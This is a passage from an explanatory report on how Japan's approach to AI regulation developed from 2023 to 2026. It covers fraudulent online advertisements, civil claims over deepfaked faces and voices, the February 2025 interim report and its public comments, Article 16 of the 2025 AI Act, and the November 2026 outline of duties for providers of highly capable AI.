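- Platforms would have to remove a fraudulent advertisement quickly after a notice from the responsible ministry.
- Platforms that failed in these duties would face orders and penalties, and perhaps have to share in compensating victims.

The team also wanted a public website for reporting fake advertisements and guidelines on how platforms should handle the reports, neither of which needs a new law. A new coordinating office would oversee the work across ministries.

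The model was Taiwan's law, which requires platforms to check advertisers' identities and remove fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours, with fines of up to 100 million Taiwan dollars. According to the Taiwanese authorities, reports of such advertisements fell from about 6,000 a week to between dozens and hundreds after the identity rule took effect in May 2025. The figures cover reports, not money lost. The team acknowledged that fraudsters had begun moving to ordinary posts and single-page websites. It also had no firm answer on foreign advertisers, who place most of the fraudulent advertisements and do not have the Japanese identity cards that it wanted platforms to check.

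The proposals go well beyond the Council's 2023 approach. The party complained less about the swindlers than about the companies that carry their advertisements, and the Council had not singled out those companies. However, the proposals were a party's requests to its own government and set no date for a bill, and it is unclear how far the government has acted on them.

Rules on advertisements would not cover frauds that use live video. In August 2026, Osaka police released part of a video call in which a man posed as a police officer, according to News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams*. Investigators suspected that AI had generated or altered his appearance.

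### Civil claims over faces and voices

People whose likenesses appear in such fakes can also sue, though it has been unclear what they could claim. The Justice Ministry set up an expert panel in April 2026 to clarify civil liability for unauthorised AI copies of people's faces and voices. The panel received a draft report on 13 July.

Japanese celebrities have a right of publicity, which lets them control the commercial value of their name and likeness. No statute contains this right, but the Supreme Court recognised it in 2012. No court has ruled on whether it covers voices. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan ministry panel says voices 'legally protected' from AI-assisted misuse* (2026) reported that the draft treats the voice as a symbol of a person's personality and would protect it. This protection would also apply when a voice merely resembles the original.

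One example is the "AI cover", in which someone makes a singer or voice actor appear to perform another artist's song and posts the result for money. Posting it only to gain followers could also infringe the right if it harms the performer's business. Selling an AI service by promoting its ability to produce a particular actor's voice could infringe it too. Human impressionists generally would not infringe the right, as long as the audience does not mistake them for the real person.

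The right of publicity does little for a schoolgirl, because her face has no market value, but the draft also relies on personal rights that do not depend on fame. It concludes that a fake recording of a voice actor reading an obscene text may be unlawful if the harm to the actor's honour and private life exceeds a tolerable limit, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to protect rights of voices over generative AI use* (2026). The draft is firmer on sexual images of real people, saying that making and publishing them is "highly likely" to infringe the person's rights because it damages their dignity.

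Both the classmate and the actress could use this argument without showing that the picture was legally obscene, and the actress's age would not matter. The Japan Publicity Right Protection Organization, which consists mainly of talent agencies, counted more than 40,000 suspected unauthorised images and videos of celebrities in two months of 2025. It estimated the losses at 2 billion to 4.5 billion yen, although its members have an interest in a high figure.

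The ministry planned to publish a final version as early as August 2026 and hoped people would use it in lawsuits and in developing AI. Such guidelines do not bind judges, and a victim still has to find out who made an image before suing them.

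## The dispute over new legislation, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the Council wanted new rules only where existing law fell short, but did not say how to judge whether it did. Officials returned to this question that November, after critics argued that voluntary rules might not reduce the risks enough and that healthy competition might itself require regulation. In May 2024 the AI Strategy Team, the officials who worked alongside the Council, answered it in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, a paper on how Japan should regulate AI.

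### The May 2024 paper

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party was already discussing hard law. In February 2024, four lawyers, including Jun Okada, the lawyer on the Council, and a law professor working with the party's AI project team asked in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024) whether the most powerful models needed legal regulation, since Europe, the United States and China were moving that way. In April, the party settled on voluntary action, supported by soft law and "the minimum necessary hard law", in its *AIホワイトペーパー2024 概要版* (2024).

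The same month, the internal affairs and economy ministries published the AI business guidelines, the main piece of soft law. The guidelines set out ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The ministries intended to keep updating the guidelines.

The officials still wanted to use soft law as far as possible, but acknowledged that Japan had no binding law aimed at large or high-risk AI systems. They thought the country might need one for high-risk uses and for AI that could lead to crime or human rights violations. One option was "co-regulation", in which a statute sets the basic duties and a specialist body works out the details with companies.

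They dealt separately with AI that people are likely to misuse. If misuse had caused harm or probably would, they wanted the government to investigate where necessary, publish its findings and warn the public. They also relayed calls for orders to fix a system and for publishing the names of those responsible. Their model was software security, where a state agency already investigates flaws and publishes advice for companies or users on dealing with them. They suggested considering a similar arrangement at the AI Safety Institute, the state body that works on methods for evaluating AI.

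The officials described three technical measures against AI-made false information: watermarks that identify content as AI-made, provenance data attached to genuine content, and labels that platforms add when they recognise AI material. They also hoped for concrete steps that might include a duty to disclose deepfakes, which the EU was then considering. This went further than the Council had in 2023, when it left out any duty to label.

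### What platforms have to do

Parliament passed the Information Distribution Platform Act the same month. The law requires large platforms to respond faster to removal requests and to be open about how they handle them. It came into force in April 2025.

The law helps most when a post violates somebody's rights. A schoolgirl who finds a fake nude of herself on a large social network can ask the platform to remove it, and the platform must answer her. But a fake picture of a flooded town may have no victim to make the request, which is also a limit of defamation law. The law also places its duties on the platform that carries the picture, not on the website that made it.

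Meanwhile, the Internal Affairs Ministry had asked its panel on online information, which had heard from Yamaguchi and Echizen in 2023, to consider a wider set of measures, including legal ones. The panel made its recommendations in September 2024. The Council took only technical proposals from them, saying that the government should support tools that recognise AI-made content and systems that establish whether content and its publisher are reliable.

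### The interim report of February 2025

In July 2024 the government set up an AI system study group under the Council to decide, among other things, whether Japan needed an AI law. Matsuo chaired both bodies. They heard from fifteen researchers, companies and others, and published their joint interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025.

The report includes a long chart that matches the risks of AI to existing laws. Three of its entries matter most here:

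| Risk | Example | Laws the members listed |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Sexual images of a person made without consent, or fraud by a caller with a celebrity's or acquaintance's voice | Civil Code; Penal Code, including defamation, obscenity and fraud; child pornography law; Information Distribution Platform Act |
| Disinformation | AI-made falsehoods about a candidate, spread to disrupt an election | Civil Code; defamation; administrative law; Public Offices Election Act; Information Distribution Platform Act |
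| Loss of control over AI with human-level general ability | Social disorder | None |

The chart covers sexual images and election law, which the Tentative Summary had not mentioned. However, it shows only that a law is relevant to a problem, not that the law is enough to solve it. The members listed the child pornography law for deepfakes two months before Tottori complained that the authorities were not strictly applying that law to deepfakes, and more than a year before the Nagoya judgment. Their example of disinformation is also an easier case for existing law because it has a named victim, the candidate.

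The members started with existing laws and guidelines partly because ministries can update guidelines quickly. Penalties make rules easier to enforce, but legislators need time to define exactly what the rules forbid, and by then the technology may have changed. The members also thought that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new law might make them abandon research or products that it did not prohibit. The members therefore wanted to limit regulation to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily.

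This argument is reasonable for companies that develop AI, but much weaker for deepfakes. People who sell fake nudes of celebrities don't share those companies' caution about compliance, and making such sales a clear criminal offence would hardly discourage medical AI. The electronics industry association JEITA objected to the argument on different grounds. It said that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of Japanese companies are a poor starting point.

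The case for legislative restraint is stronger for disinformation. A general ban on false information would require an official, a judge or a platform to decide what is false, often during an election and before the facts are clear. That could suppress honest mistakes, satire and accurate reports that embarrass the government. Laws on fraud and defamation are narrower, but they protect free expression by requiring a specific harm. The argument is much weaker for sexual deepfakes, because a prosecutor can show the harm without settling any political question.

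The members were more cautious about labels than the officials had been in May 2024. They wrote that some countries require companies to disclose AI-made content and that Japan should watch these rules. They supported watermarks and provenance technology, naming Originator Profile and C2PA as examples, but did not propose making these tools compulsory.

### 4,557 comments

The members cited an international KPMG survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules and laws were enough for AI to be used safely, the lowest share of any country surveyed. About 77% thought AI needed regulation.

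The government took comments on the draft from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. The results, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), show a sharp split between individuals and organisations. Individuals sent 4,217 of the 4,557 comments, and the passage on law and soft law drew more of them than any other. Many wanted a law with penalties because they thought existing laws and guidelines were not enough. They asked for compulsory watermarks or similar rules to prevent defamation and child pornography made with deepfakes, and one wanted AI systems to block sexual images of identifiable people even for private use.

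The 38 companies and other organisations worried more about the burden of inspections and certification. Google and Fujitsu supported building on existing law, and the Japan Association of New Economy warned that penalties could discourage research. But the Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted labels on AI-made content and a duty to disclose who had made a deepfake, so that victims could seek a remedy. NAFCA, an association for anime and film culture, asked the members to list pornographic or defamatory use of a person's voice as a leading example of the risks.

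The comments are better evidence of what the objections were than of how many people shared them, because only 1,868 individuals took part, all by choice, and many were mainly concerned about copyright.

The secretariat answered the calls for penalties by pointing out that the Penal Code and other laws already dealt with misuse. It added three cases to the report: a sexual video with a celebrity's face swapped in, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud using an AI-made female character. It also added that future guidelines might include a request that developers reduce improper output. The cases show that police can use existing law against some offenders, but they do not address the objection that it misses others, such as someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it.

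The secretariat told members on 4 February that none of the changes altered the report's substance, according to the minutes (*AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025).

### What the members disputed

The members approved the report without objection, but they differed on legislation. In December 2024 one of them described investment frauds that used deepfakes, fake shopping sites and AI-driven phishing. The member argued that technology was moving much faster than legislation and that consumers needed strict legal rules against such schemes. Another member wanted the government to start from existing laws and guidelines, identify the risks in each industry that these did not cover, and only then discuss hard law. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), do not name either speaker.

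A third member proposed that ministries first check whether people using AI were obeying existing laws, and enforce those laws. If they found a gap, the government should fill it with legislation or guidelines. This was probably the most practical suggestion, because it would have turned the Council's vague test of insufficiency into a task for particular ministries. The member was mostly talking about AI in recruitment, but the same check would have been useful for sexual deepfakes.

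At the February meeting, a member argued that innovation and regulation need not conflict, but that where they did, the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights could outweigh innovation in the short term. Matsuo viewed the compromise more favourably. In December he had told members that it went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law, because it would give the state some power to investigate while keeping the rules flexible.

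### The AI Act and Article 16

Parliament passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. In *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), the Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about it. Most of the Act therefore concerns research, planning and the new AI Strategic Headquarters. The law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) pointed out in *日本のAI法制* that only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, really places a duty on companies. It requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures.

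Article 16 is the government's main tool against misuse. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that the government gathers information on AI development and use, and analyses cases in which improper use has violated people's rights. It can then give businesses guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". Neither article carries a penalty.

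If a website turns pupils' photographs into nudes, Article 16 of the AI Act lets officials ask the operator how the service works and what it does to block images of children. They can also study the harm, advise the operator to change the system, and warn schools and parents. If the operator does not reply, officials cannot fine it under the Act and would have to turn to the police or another law.

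This is close to what the officials proposed in May 2024, but without the orders to fix a system. It could still be useful, since a well-known company may not want to ignore the government, and an investigation can produce evidence for a later law. It is much weaker against an anonymous operator abroad.

The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take action if necessary. Pressure for new legislation soon resumed, and not only over deepfakes. In November 2025 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association said new legislation for the age of generative AI was urgent. Its main complaint was that AI companies were using news without permission, which it thought would weaken journalism and the public's right to know. It also criticised the government for allowing less than a week for comments on its draft AI plan. The association has a commercial interest in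 the issue, though a loss of reporting would also make false information harder to correct.

By May 2026 the ruling party's project team was asking for penalties against platforms that carried fraudulent advertisements. In July, in its second basic plan on AI, the cabinet promised to review the AI Act and related rules actively and continuously.

### The revision of November 2026

The review came quickly. In October 2026 the government's expert panel on AI set up a working group in response to growing concern that highly capable AI could endanger lives, through misuse or by behaving unexpectedly, rather than in response to deepfakes. Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the seven-member group. Three members, Okada, Naoto Ikegai and Keiji Tonomura, had helped to write the February 2024 draft on regulating powerful models.

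At the first meeting, on 28 October, a member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not in others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that Article 16 concerns violations that have already happened, so it was doubtful that officials could demand a report when there was only a danger of a violation. Others were wary of trying to cover every risk in the AI Act, or of a law that would burden Japanese companies while foreign ones ignored it.

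On 11 November the secretariat proposed a way to limit the law's scope. It divided AI systems by capability and risks by type, and concluded that the need for hard law was high only where a highly capable system posed one of a few specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

The group also heard from six companies that day. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a system. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to apply equally to services from abroad.

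The working group's outline followed on 18 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the outline would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and issue orders, and the AI Safety Institute would get a larger role. The rules would apply to foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan.

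A provider could face a penalty for failing to report or defying the authorities, but not for poor safeguards alone. The outline leaves open how capable a system must be to fall under the rules, how large the penalties would be and when the government would submit a bill. By 29 November the government had settled on an outline with the same main elements, according to a Chinese summary on Sina of a Kyodo report.

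The group aimed these duties at cyberattacks, at terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and at AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disorder. It thought a single law for all AI risks would be inappropriate. None of the five legal provisions that Nihon Jiji Shimbun listed from the 18 November outline deals specifically with deepfakes or disinformation.

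This is consistent with the chart in the February 2025 report. During the consultation on that report, JEITA urged the government to focus any new law on risks for which the members had found no existing statute, such as loss of control over AI, and the revision roughly does so. The weakness of this approach is that a risk can get less attention because several laws already cover it, even if those laws are inadequate.

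Deepfakes and disinformation therefore remain under existing laws and the AI business guidelines, whose section on risks is also under review. A separate working group met three times about that section between August and October 2026, but the secretariat has not published its papers for any of the meetings, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026).

One of the working group's arguments for penalties, that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, also applies to deepfakes. The outline records the lack of cooperation but does not name the companies or the subjects of the inquiries. The new reporting duties would let officials compel answers from the providers of the most capable systems. But a small website that makes fake nude images from people's photographs would probably fall below the capability threshold, and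 its operator could still ignore an Article 16 inquiry without penalty.
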